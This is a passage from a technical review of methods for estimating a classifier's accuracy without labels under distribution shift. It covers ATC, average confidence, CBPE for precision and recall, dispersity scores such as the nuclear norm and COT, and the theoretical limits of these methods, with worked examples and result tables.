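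The last two rows come from BREEDS. ATC with entropy was again the best method for unseen sub-classes, but its error there ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across the four BREEDS datasets. Its error ranged from 4.2 to 10.3 points when the sub-classes were familiar and only the corruptions or natural shifts were new.

The BREEDS tests also showed the weakness of fitting a regression. On one dataset, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for DoC on labelled shifts with familiar sub-classes and applied it to unseen sub-classes. This cut DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without a regression.

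Temperature scaling greatly reduced AC's error in these tests, from 18.13 to 6.02 points on ImageNet's natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues had found that it made AC worse. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that neither study reports how well calibrated its models were before or after scaling. A difference in calibration might explain the contradiction.

### Why ATC works for some shifts and not others

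Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, but they also describe a simple two-class problem in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. In that problem, one feature always identifies the true class, a second usually agrees with it, and the classifier relies on both. The shift changes how often the two features agree.

In an invented example with two classes, the true class's logit leads the other's by at least 3 when the features agree, so all predictions are right. When the features disagree, the lead is spread evenly between −2 and 4. The wrong class has the larger logit when the lead is negative, so a third of these predictions are wrong.

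Confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the logits. If the threshold is set at the confidence for a gap of 1, a third of the disagreeing inputs fall below it (those with leads between −1 and 1), and none of the agreeing inputs do. The share below the threshold equals the error rate in each group, so it also equals the error rate in any mixture of the two. If the share of disagreeing inputs rises from 10% to 60%, the error rate and ATC's estimate of it both rise from 3.3% to 20%.

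The match fails if the inputs within a group change. Suppose the reliable feature becomes weaker, so that the leads of the disagreeing inputs run only from −2 to 0.5. Then 80% of the predictions in this group are wrong, but only 60% fall below the threshold, so ATC overestimates the accuracy.

ATC can also underestimate accuracy, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 80% of source inputs are easy, with a confidence of 0.95, and 20% are hard, with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. The accuracy is 90%, so ATC sets its threshold at 0.7, which puts 10% of the inputs (half of the hard ones) below it. If the share of hard inputs then rises to 60%, the accuracy falls to 80%, which AC estimates correctly. But 30% of the inputs are now below the threshold, so ATC estimates 70%.

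In this example, ATC's estimate falls twice as fast as average confidence. This may partly explain why ATC works well with neural networks, whose confidence usually falls too slowly under shift. Exaggerating the fall can compensate for that, but if a model stays calibrated, it makes the accuracy estimate too low.

Kivimäki and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. They trained seven classifiers, none of them neural networks, on data with two features and two classes. Hard inputs made up 20% of the training data, and they raised this share to as much as 60% in the target data. They drew 1,000 batches of 500 inputs at each level, because a monitoring system often has only a few hundred new predictions. The best boundary between the classes was a straight line in one scenario and a curve in the other. The table gives the MAE in points, averaged over classifiers and levels of shift.

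| Scenario | Scores | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | Original | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Straight boundary | Recalibrated on source data | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Curved boundary | Original | 6.1 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Curved boundary | Recalibrated on source data | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

A useful estimate should at least be better than assuming that accuracy hasn't changed. At the strongest shift in the straight-boundary scenario, the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had fallen by 3.1 points. AC's estimate was off by 1.1 points and ATC's by 6.1, so assuming no change would have been better than using ATC.

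ATC's estimates were especially inaccurate for nearest-neighbour classifiers, with errors of about 15 to 28 points on the original scores. These classifiers choose a class by a vote among the most similar training examples. With five neighbours and two classes, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so no threshold may come close to reproducing the source accuracy. ATC did better than AC for random forests in the straight-boundary scenario under the strongest shift, with errors of 1.9 against 2.9 points after recalibration. The random forests' calibration had worsened more than that of most other models.

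The averages for the curved boundary depend heavily on two classifiers that were too simple for the task. Under the strongest shift, they were right only 52% of the time, and AC's estimates for them were off by 15 and 27 points even after recalibration. For XGBoost, AC's error never exceeded 1.1 points. Across all models and shifts, AC's error after recalibration correlated at 0.98 or higher with the calibration error on the target data, so the quality of AC's estimates depends mainly on keeping the model calibrated.

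Kivimäki and colleagues also derived confidence intervals for AC. They assume that each prediction is correct independently, with probability equal to its confidence, and compute the distribution of the number of correct predictions. In simulations with calibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the batch's true accuracy about 95% of the time. The intervals account only for chance variation, so if the model is overconfident on the target data, a narrow interval can lie entirely above the true accuracy.

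### Which score to use in ATC

ATC's estimate depends only on how the score ranks the inputs. Maaz and colleagues proved that two scores that put all outputs in the same order always give the same estimate, because the same inputs fall above the threshold. With two classes, MSP, entropy and several other common scores rank inputs the same way, so the choice among them doesn't change the estimate. Temperature scaling doesn't change it in that case either.

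With more classes, the choice between entropy and MSP can matter. On ImageNet's natural shifts, Garg and colleagues got an estimation error of 0.80 points with entropy and 2.17 with MSP, both after temperature scaling. On corrupted ImageNet images, MSP had the lower error after scaling, at 2.53 points against 4.89. Before scaling, entropy had the lower error on those images, at 2.61 against 3.34, so scaling reduced the error for MSP and increased it for entropy.

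Maaz and colleagues compared six scores on three text datasets, using DistilBERT, a language model, as the classifier. They varied the number of classes, and for each number they resampled the labelled source set 1,000 times. MSP had the lowest average error most often on two of the datasets, in 7 of 18 cases on tweets labelled with emojis and 39 of 75 on banking queries. It did not have the lowest average error in any of the four cases on tweets labelled with emotions.

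They recommend MSP because the scores usually gave similar results and MSP is the fastest to compute. But some differences were large. With five types of banking query, the error was 16.3 points with MSP and 9.9 with entropy. They also drew their source and target data from the same datasets, so these tests provide little evidence about which score works best under shift. When Garg and colleagues tested on sub-classes missing from training, entropy beat MSP on all four datasets.

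### Estimating precision and recall

Accuracy can hide important failures when one class is rare. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that never reports fraud is 99% accurate. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) calculates both without labels from an estimated confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of predicted and actual class.

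CBPE starts from the calibrated probability s that an input belongs to the positive class. If the model predicts "positive" for an input with s = 0.9, that prediction counts as 0.9 of a true positive and 0.1 of a false positive. If it predicts "negative" for an input with s = 0.2, that counts as 0.8 of a true negative and 0.2 of a false negative. Adding up these fractions over all inputs gives the expected confusion matrix.

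Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of ten patients has a disease, giving 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. It predicts "positive" when the probability is at least 0.5, so it makes four positive and six negative predictions.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Actually positive | Sum of s = 3.35 | Sum of s = 1.15 |
| Actually negative | Sum of (1 − s) = 0.65 | Sum of (1 − s) = 4.85 |

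The estimated accuracy is (3.35 + 4.85)/10 = 82%, the same as AC would give. The estimated precision is 3.35/4 = 84%, and the estimated recall is 3.35/(3.35 + 1.15) = 74%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 3.35/(4.5 + 4) = 79%.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) used this method to estimate F1 scores with an open-source library from NannyML, a maker of monitoring software. Kivimäki and colleagues, two of whom work for NannyML, later proved that the estimated shares of right and wrong predictions within each predicted class are unbiased if the model is calibrated on the target data.

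Recall and F1 need more care than accuracy and precision because the number of actual positives is itself an estimate, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. For small batches, Kivimäki and colleagues compute the exact distribution. For recall, they go through every possible pair of true-positive and false-negative counts and weight the resulting recall by the pair's probability. For batches of about 500 or more, they recommend using the ratio of the expected values, which in their simulations was off by less than 0.001 on average with 100 inputs.

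When positives are rare, miscalibration can distort the estimate of recall much more than the estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 transactions, 80 of which are expected to be frauds, and gives each of 9,900 others a fraud probability of 0.01. CBPE estimates 99 missed frauds and a recall of 80/179, or 45%. If the true fraud rate among the unflagged transactions is 0.002, the model misses only about 20 frauds and its recall is 80%. A calibration error of 0.8 percentage points puts the recall estimate off by 35 points and the accuracy estimate off by only 0.8.

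Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight real datasets with XGBoost classifiers and batches of 500 inputs. The table gives the results for four of the datasets on shifted data, as percentages, with the average estimation error in brackets.

| Dataset | Calibration error | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.14 | 96.2 (0.14) | 77.2 (0.41) | 36.8 (0.74) |
| Diabetes | 3.87 | 83.3 (3.63) | 60.5 (2.71) | 12.2 (2.67) |
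| Hypertension | 14.8 | 60.4 (6.21) | 75.3 (11.4) | 48.0 (6.38) |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 31.9 | 58.6 (31.6) | 51.3 (37.5) | 99.4 (0.14) |

The diabetes model shows why recall is worth estimating. Its accuracy of 83.3% seems respectable, but it identifies only about one in eight people with diabetes. CBPE's estimate of recall was off by less than three points, so it would have revealed the low recall.

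On the tutoring data, CBPE overestimated accuracy by almost 32 percentage points. The model had been 94.2% accurate and well calibrated on source data, but on shifted data it predicted "positive" for most cases, including many negative ones, and its confidence remained high. The estimate of recall was still nearly perfect, because a model that makes few negative predictions can't miss many positives.

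The errors in the table understate how far off the estimate for a single batch can be. Kivimäki and colleagues call them mean absolute errors, but the smallest are too small for that with batches of 500, so overestimates and underestimates must have cancelled out. For recall on the unemployment data, two standard deviations of the error came to 15 percentage points. Only 5.2% of the people in that dataset are positives, so a batch contains about 26 of them, and each one changes recall by almost four points.

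### Adjusting the scores to the target data

AC and CBPE depend on calibration, so several newer methods try to repair it on the target data. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki et al., 2025) proposes a method that learns from the unlabelled target data how to adjust the estimate for covariate shift. It needs only the model's predictions and probabilities, not access to the model itself. It outperformed the other methods tested on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data, but this result doesn't carry over to concept shift.

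Temperature scaling can give poor accuracy estimates for rare classes because it uses one temperature for all classes, and the common classes largely determine its value. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that this leaves large estimation errors for rare classes in medical images, and fits separate calibration parameters for each class. These parameters are harder to estimate for rare classes because they have few labelled examples.

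Recalibration can't be expected to help with inputs unlike anything in the source data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) measures how far each target input's internal features lie from those of the nearest training examples. The method counts inputs beyond a certain distance as errors and uses a confidence-based method to estimate accuracy on the rest. This would help with the house numbers that a CIFAR-10 network classified with a mean confidence of 0.800, if their features lie far from the training data. But if the model classifies some distant inputs correctly, counting them all as errors makes the estimate too low.

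Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second model. It is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which may cope better with the shift. They adjust its temperature so that its predictions are distributed like those of the original model, then combine the two models' predictions, weighted by confidence, into a reference. They estimate accuracy from how closely the original model agrees with this reference. They report consistent and substantial improvements over earlier methods, but shared errors still count as agreement.

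## Adding the spread of predicted classes across a batch

AC, DoC and ATC depend on how confident each prediction is but not on which class the model predicts. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of inputs from four classes, and the model gives every input a probability of 0.95 for the first class. Average confidence is 95%, but accuracy is 25%, because the model is right only on inputs from the first class. Without labels, the only visible sign of the problem is that the model predicts the same class for every input.

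Milder versions of this failure are common under shift. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, explain that inputs from many classes may end up in a few clusters in the model's feature space. The model then predicts some classes too often and others hardly at all. They call how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes "dispersity". As a first test, they counted how often each of four ImageNet networks predicted each class on corrupted images and computed the entropy of those counts. For all four networks, the rank correlation between this entropy and accuracy across the corrupted test sets was above 0.95.

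Dispersity can't replace confidence, though. A model that gives 0.25 to each of four classes on every input has an even average prediction, but none of its individual predictions favors a class. A useful score should be high only if the individual predictions are confident and the predicted classes vary across the batch.

### Three ways to combine confidence and dispersity

One such score subtracts the average softmax entropy of a batch from the entropy of its average prediction. If pᵢ is the softmax output for input i and p̄ is the average output over all n inputs, the score is

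I = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

In the four-class example, the model gives 0.95 to the same class on every input and splits the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three. Every prediction equals the average prediction, so the entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 0.253 nats, and the score is zero. If the model instead favored each class on a quarter of the inputs, still with probability 0.95, the average prediction would be uniform, with an entropy of log 4, or 1.386 nats. The average entropy would still be 0.253 nats, so the score would be 1.133.

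The formula is the same as for mutual information among ensemble members, with inputs in place of members. The score is therefore the mutual information between the input and the predicted class, and it does not use the true labels. A high value is a good sign here because different inputs should get different predictions, whereas in an ensemble it means the members disagree about one input.

The nuclear norm combines the same two properties in another way. The softmax outputs form a prediction matrix P, with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the K classes. The nuclear norm ‖P‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions. If all the rows are identical, there is only one direction and so only one singular value above zero. Deng and colleagues divide the sum by its largest possible value:

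N = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, K) · n)

With at least as many inputs as classes, N reaches 1 only if every prediction is certain and the model predicts all classes equally often. In the four-class example, the output vector has length 0.950, so the only nonzero singular value is 0.950√n. Dividing by √(4n) gives an N of about 0.48. The lowest possible value is 1/K, for a model that gives all classes the same probability on every input.

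Confidence optimal transport (COT) produces an accuracy estimate directly. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) introduced it because earlier methods often underestimate the error rate, sometimes by a lot. The paper links this to "pseudo-label shift", a difference between the class shares that the model predicts and the true class shares in the target data. COT assumes that the true shares are the same as in the source data and works as follows:

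1. Assign a class to every target input so that the assigned classes have the source shares.
2. Count a cost of 1 − pₖ for assigning class k to an input, where pₖ is the model's probability for that class.
3. Choose the assignment with the lowest total cost, and report the average cost as the error rate.

In the example, COT has to assign the first class to a quarter of the inputs, at a cost of 0.05 each, and the other classes to the rest, at a cost of 0.983 each. The average cost is 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 25%, which is correct.

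The table compares the scores for three models on four balanced classes.

| Model's output | True accuracy | AC | Batch mutual information (nats) | Nuclear norm | COT's accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for the same class every time | 25% | 95% | 0 | 0.48 | 25% |
| 0.25 for every class | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.95 for each class equally often, right 95% of the time | 95% | 95% | 1.13 | 0.95 | 95% |

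The nuclear norm differs between the first two models although they are equally accurate, so it can't be read as an accuracy.

### Twelve scores for one model on many test sets

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve scores in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. Six depend only on confidence: AC, average entropy, ATC, DoC, the average energy score and a score from *MANO* (2024), which replaces the softmax with another normalisation when the model is unsure. Two depend only on dispersity: the entropy of the average prediction, and the class transport distance, which measures how far the predicted class counts are from equal. The other four combine both: batch mutual information, the nuclear norm, COT and SoftmaxCorr, which compares correlations between class probabilities with an ideal pattern.

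Their first task was to track one model's accuracy across many test sets. They used three networks for CIFAR-10, three for CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of birds) and five for ImageNet, including two vision-language models. Each network classified 95 corrupted versions of its test set, made with 19 types of corruption at five intensities. The ImageNet models also classified 30 versions with effects that vary with depth, such as fog and blurred backgrounds.

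For each model and score, Deng and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the score to the true accuracy and computed R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. The table gives the average R² for seven of the scores.

| Test sets | AC | Entropy | ATC | Class transport distance | Nuclear norm | COT | Batch mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
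| CUB-200, corrupted | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.876 | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet, depth effects | 0.956 | 0.916 | 0.985 | 0.875 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.958 |

They report overall averages of 0.863 for AC, 0.851 for entropy, 0.891 for ATC and 0.984 for the nuclear norm. The figures for AC and ATC don't match the table, whose rows average 0.874 and 0.877, but the nuclear norm is well ahead by either set of figures. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on the depth effects.

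The nuclear norm was also the most consistent score. For ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet images, it still had an R² of 0.967, while entropy had 0.355, AC 0.543 and ATC 0.409. Batch mutual information fell to 0.449, probably because average entropy is one of its two terms. These low values may not be typical of ConvNeXt, however. In the 2023 study, entropy had an R² of 0.866 for a ConvNeXt of the same size on the same benchmark, and in the 2025 study it had 0.939 for ConvNeXt on the depth effects.

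### Why a high R² is not yet an accuracy estimate

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, but estimating accuracy from a score also requires the line's slope and intercept, which have to be fitted on labelled test sets. Suppose a model's nuclear norm is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three labelled sets, and its accuracy is 80%, 60% and 40%. R² is 1, and the line is accuracy = 2 × score − 1. A score of 0.75 on a new batch then implies an accuracy of 50%, whereas reading the score directly as accuracy would give 75%.

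The model's accuracy must also vary across the labelled sets, so ordinary source data are not enough. Deng and colleagues fitted their lines on artificially corrupted images. With the nuclear norm, six natural ImageNet test sets, including sketches and artistic renditions, fell close to the line. ATC and DoC gave inaccurate estimates for the sketches and for ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects taken from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Corrupted sets are easy to make because the images keep their original labels. But as with DoC and regression, a line fitted on one kind of shift may not hold for another.

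The same step appears outside classification. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) estimates the accuracy of models that locate objects in images. It computes two scores on transformed versions of several labelled datasets and fits a linear regression from the scores to accuracy. It tests the regression by leaving one dataset out of the fit and estimating accuracy on the untransformed version of that dataset.

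R² also doesn't reflect an advantage of AC, DoC and ATC, which is that they estimate accuracy without a fitted line. If AC were always 20 points too high, its R² would still be perfect. Li and colleagues, who proposed adding a foundation model's predictions, avoided this problem by comparing estimation errors on 18 combinations of source and test data. The best earlier method was a variant of COT that, like ATC, counts inputs beyond a threshold instead of averaging their costs. Its average error was 6.72 percentage points. Li and colleagues' method had an error of 6.53 points with one foundation model and 7.32 with another. Even with the best of these methods, you often couldn't tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 75%.

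Dispersity also needs a reasonably large batch, because a small one may miss some classes by chance. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues kept between 20% and 90% of each ImageNet test set, and the nuclear norm's R² stayed above 0.96. Each full set had 50,000 images, so even the smallest samples had about ten images per class, more than many monitoring systems collect between checks.

### Choosing among candidate models

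A developer who wants the best of several models for new, unlabelled data only needs to rank them, so there is no need to fit a line that converts scores to accuracies. The simplest approach is to pick the model with the highest accuracy on source data. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?*, tested this with 173 ImageNet models and 89 vision-language models. Source accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.954 with true accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, but only 0.452 on artistic renditions. One reason is that vision-language models and ordinary networks with the same source accuracy lose different amounts of accuracy under shift.

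Deng and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 with all twelve scores and thirteen test sets. The table gives the rank correlation between score and true performance on five of the test sets. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour, and iWildCam consists of wildlife-camera photographs in 182 classes.

| Test data | AC | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | Batch mutual information |
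|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected | 0.709 | 0.994 | 0.939 | 0.828 | 0.507 |
| ImageNet, artistic renditions | 0.828 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy noise | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.839 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.618 |
| iWildCam | 0.912 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.864 | −0.190 |

ATC was best when the shift was mild. It sets each model's threshold from that model's source accuracy, so its ranking partly follows the ranking by source accuracy, which is still nearly right on newly collected images of the same kind. Under heavy noise and on Camelyon17, confidence was almost useless for ranking the models, while the nuclear norm still worked fairly well. Averaged over the three groups of test sets, the correlation was 0.656 for AC, 0.760 for ATC and 0.883 for the nuclear norm.

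The Camelyon17 figures come from only 45 models, so a correlation of 0.192 is compatible with no relation at all. The two studies also report different correlations for SoftmaxCorr, 0.420 in 2024 and 0.630 in 2025, though both used 45 models. In 2024, Tu and colleagues considered every score they tested less useful on this dataset. They suspected that models with the same source accuracy had learned to rely on different misleading features, and so behaved differently on the new slides.

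Tu and colleagues also tested whether certainty and dispersity are both needed. On artistic renditions, SoftmaxCorr had a correlation of 0.951, against 0.851 for certainty alone and 0.743 for dispersity alone. On DomainNet, which contains drawings and other images in several styles, the figures were 0.740, 0.412 and 0.139, in the same order.

Models that answer in free text have no fixed list of classes, so their dispersity can't be measured and only their confidence is available. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) ranked dozens of models that answer questions about images. They scored each answer by the probability of its least likely token (a word or part of a word) and averaged these scores over the questions. The rank correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy averaged 0.76 over nine benchmarks, compared with 0.60 for ranking models by their accuracy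 on other benchmarks.

Labelling a few examples may work as well. On four benchmarks, Tu and colleagues compared ranking models by the score with ranking them by accuracy on 50 labelled questions. The labelled questions gave a better ranking on two benchmarks (0.92 against 0.82, and 0.98 against 0.93) and a worse one on the other two (0.89 against 0.92, and 0.35 against 0.56). Closely related models were harder to rank. Among 15 variants of one model, the score had a correlation of 0.97 on a benchmark where their accuracies differed by more than 20 points, but only 0.29 where they differed by 4. Tu and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model to rank highly by this score without being accurate.

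### When the true classes are unbalanced

Scores that rise when predictions are spread evenly across classes can be low for an accurate model if the true classes are unbalanced. Suppose that 85% of inputs belong to one class and 5% to each of three others, and that a model classifies all of them correctly with complete certainty. AC is correct at 100%, but the nuclear norm is only 0.80, and batch mutual information is 0.59 nats out of a possible 1.39. COT estimates an accuracy of 40% under the assumption of equal class shares, which Deng and colleagues make in their comparison. Its estimate would be correct if it used shares from source data with the same imbalance, but not if the shares changed between the source data and the batch, because COT would then assign the classes in the wrong proportions.

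To measure the effect of class imbalance, Deng and colleagues removed images from corrupted ImageNet test sets until the rarest class had between 10% and 80% as many images as the most common one. They compared the results for a Vision Transformer with lines fitted on balanced sets. AC and DoC stayed close to their lines at every level of imbalance. The two scores based only on dispersity did poorly throughout. The four combined scores were useful when the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one, but unreliable below that.

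On iWildCam, where some animals are much more common than others, the entropy of the average prediction had a correlation of −0.415 with performance, so it tended to rank worse models higher. This is probably because better models' predictions match the uneven class shares more closely. Batch mutual information, which includes this entropy, also had a slightly negative correlation with performance. The nuclear norm had a much higher correlation, at 0.876, but AC had the higher of the two, at 0.912.

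AC may be less robust when the training data are also unbalanced. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, models trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. These errors can cancel in the average on source data, but they no longer cancel if rare classes become more common in the target data. The imbalance test could not reveal this problem because it used a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, whose training set is roughly balanced.

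Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the true class shares instead of equal ones. Those shares are unknown without labels, but we can estimate them if each class still looks the same as in the source data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two main approaches, and the simpler one uses the confusion matrix. Suppose a model predicts "cat" for 90% of cats and 20% of dogs in the source data. If it predicts "cat" for 34% of a new batch, the share of cats, c, must satisfy 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.34, so c is 20%.

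This correction fails when the shift changes how the classes look, which is also when predictions tend to collapse. If the four-class model was nearly perfect on source data, the method would estimate from its predictions that almost the whole batch belongs to the first class. An accurate model on such a batch and a collapsed model on a balanced one can produce the same outputs, so telling them apart requires outside information.

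SoftmaxCorr estimates the class shares by averaging the predictions of a large vision-language model. In the 2024 study by Tu and colleagues, this worked well on ObjectNet, whose classes are unbalanced, and a less accurate vision-language model also gave useful results. On iWildCam, however, SoftmaxCorr's correlation with performance was only 0.619.

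## What no confidence score can reveal

Telling an accurate model from a collapsed one is hard because of a more general problem. Garg and colleagues proved that any method for estimating target accuracy from only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs must rely on assumptions about the shift. Target accuracy can be determined for every possible classifier only if the data and assumptions together allow just one p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, for the target data.

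If they do, the accuracy is the probability that the predicted class is right, averaged over the target inputs. The proof of the other direction, for two classes, is as follows.

1. Suppose that two versions of p(y|x), called A and B, both fit everything that is known but differ on some inputs.
2. Build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever A makes class 1 more likely than B does, and class 1 wherever A makes it less likely.
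3. On all of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under A than under B, so its error rate is higher under A.
4. The available data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell which error rate is the true one.

This classifier was constructed only for the proof. A real one may be easier to assess, because the differences between A and B can cancel out. For example, a model that predicts class 1 for every input has an accuracy equal to the share of class 1, so knowing that share is enough. But without any assumption about the shift, a real classifier could have any accuracy, because the target labels could match all of its predictions or none of them.

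*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true class at a guaranteed rate. Two target distributions can have the same inputs but require different lists. A method that keeps its guarantee under one must include unnecessary classes under the other.

### One batch, two accuracies

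Suppose half of the patients a clinic tests for a disease have it. Of the ill patients, 90% have a cough, and of the healthy ones, 30% do. A classifier that predicts "ill" for everyone with a cough and "healthy" for everyone else is right for 90% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 80%. Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 60% to 78%.

An epidemic could explain the rise through label shift, where the disease causes coughs as often as before but more patients have it. The share of ill patients, q, must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.78, so q would be 80%. The accuracy would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

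Or local doctors may have started to refer more people with coughs. This would be covariate shift, where a cough means the same as before but more patients have one. In the source data, the classifier is right for 75% of patients with a cough and 87.5% of those without, so its accuracy would now be 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.75%.

| | Source | Target, label shift | Target, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
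| Patients with a cough | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 80% | 61.25% |
| Chance of illness with a cough | 75% | 92.3% | 75% |
| Chance of illness without a cough | 12.5% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% | 77.75% |

Only the first row is visible without labels, and it is the same for both explanations. Yet the classifier has improved by 6 points under one explanation and got slightly worse under the other.

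Confidence scores can't show which of the two cases occurred. If the classifier is calibrated on the source data, its confidence is 0.75 for patients with a cough and 0.875 for those without, so average confidence (AC) on the new patients is 77.75%. That is the correct accuracy under covariate shift, but AC gives the same estimate whether or not covariate shift occurred. Confidence optimal transport (COT), which assumes that half of the patients are still ill, estimates 63.75% and is wrong in both cases.

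Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. They also state that the two kinds of shift give different error rates for every classifier, but this rests on a sign error in their derivation. For example, if 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy had a cough, the accuracy would be 90% under either kind of shift, however common coughs became. Their conclusion that no single method works for all shifts still holds, because one classifier whose two error rates differ is enough to prove it.

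### Changes that leave no trace

In the clinic, the unlabelled data at least show that something has changed. Pure concept shift doesn't even do that. Suppose a two-class model is calibrated and 90% accurate, and then 10% of the labels flip at random while the inputs stay the same. A prediction is now right if it was right before and the label did not flip, or if it was wrong and the label did:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

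Accuracy has fallen to 82%, but average confidence (AC) is still 90%, because the softmax output depends only on the input and the model, and neither has changed. Entropy, disagreement within an ensemble, distances in feature space and the spread of predicted classes also stay the same for this reason. Adding ensemble members doesn't help, and collecting a larger batch only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

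Confidence is now more reliable for ranking predictions than for estimating accuracy. An input with confidence c now has a probability of 0.1 + 0.8c of being classified correctly, so a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of 0.86, and 0.60 to 0.58. The least confident predictions are still the ones most worth sending to a doctor, but even predictions with a confidence of 1 are now wrong 10% of the time.

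All this assumes the flips are real, as when borrowers who would once have repaid now default. If they were recording errors, the model's real accuracy would still be 90% and only its measured accuracy would fall.

### When a visible change is enough

Covariate shift and label shift usually change the distribution of inputs, and if one knows which has occurred, labelled source data are enough to work out the accuracy. Under covariate shift, weighting each source example by p_target(x)/p_source(x) makes the error rate on the source data equal the error rate on the target data. In the clinic, patients with a cough get a weight of 0.78/0.60 = 1.3. This method requires every kind of target input to occur in the source data. Under label shift, the weight is p_target(y)/p_source(y), which is 1.6 for ill patients. One can recover these weights from the inputs only if no class's inputs are distributed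 like a combination of the other classes' inputs. Otherwise, the class shares can change while the overall distribution of inputs stays the same.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works under a narrower assumption, as Garg and colleagues proved for the two-class problem described earlier. The reliable feature is spread evenly over a positive range for one class and the matching negative range for the other, so its sign gives the true class. The second feature is +1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as the first. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the two features, with fixed weights, and its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero.

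ATC's estimate is correct here even if the share of inputs on which the features agree changes, as long as the classifier gives the reliable feature a positive weight. If it also gives the second feature a positive weight, all its errors occur where the features disagree, and only source examples with disagreeing features help to place the threshold. With 10,000 source examples, 1,000 of which have disagreeing features, the estimate is provably within about 7 points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. In a simulation, ATC's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy, while AC and difference of confidences (DoC) failed because the classifier was poorly calibrated.

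The guarantee no longer holds if the largest values of the reliable feature stop occurring. As in the earlier example with logits, the error rate then rises by more than the share of inputs below the threshold does, so ATC overestimates the accuracy.

In this failure, the sign of the reliable feature still gives the class, so the change is a covariate shift, and reweighting the source examples by both features would estimate the accuracy correctly. The impossibility result therefore does not explain the failure. The inputs contain the necessary information, but the confidence score loses it by reducing two features to one number.

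### Lowering entropy without lowering error

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new data while it is in use, often by minimising the entropy of its predictions. This changes the scores themselves, so a fall in entropy may no longer mean that the model has become more accurate.

The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) based on the observation that predictions with low entropy are more often right. Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside it, and works through the data batch by batch:

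1. It replaces the means and standard deviations stored from training with those of the current batch.
2. It calculates the average entropy of the predictions and adjusts each layer's scales and shifts, less than 1% of all parameters, to lower it.
3. It uses the adjusted network on the next batch.

The easiest way to lower entropy on a single input is to give all the probability to the class that already has the most, whether or not that class is correct. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by making the same adjustments for every input in a batch.

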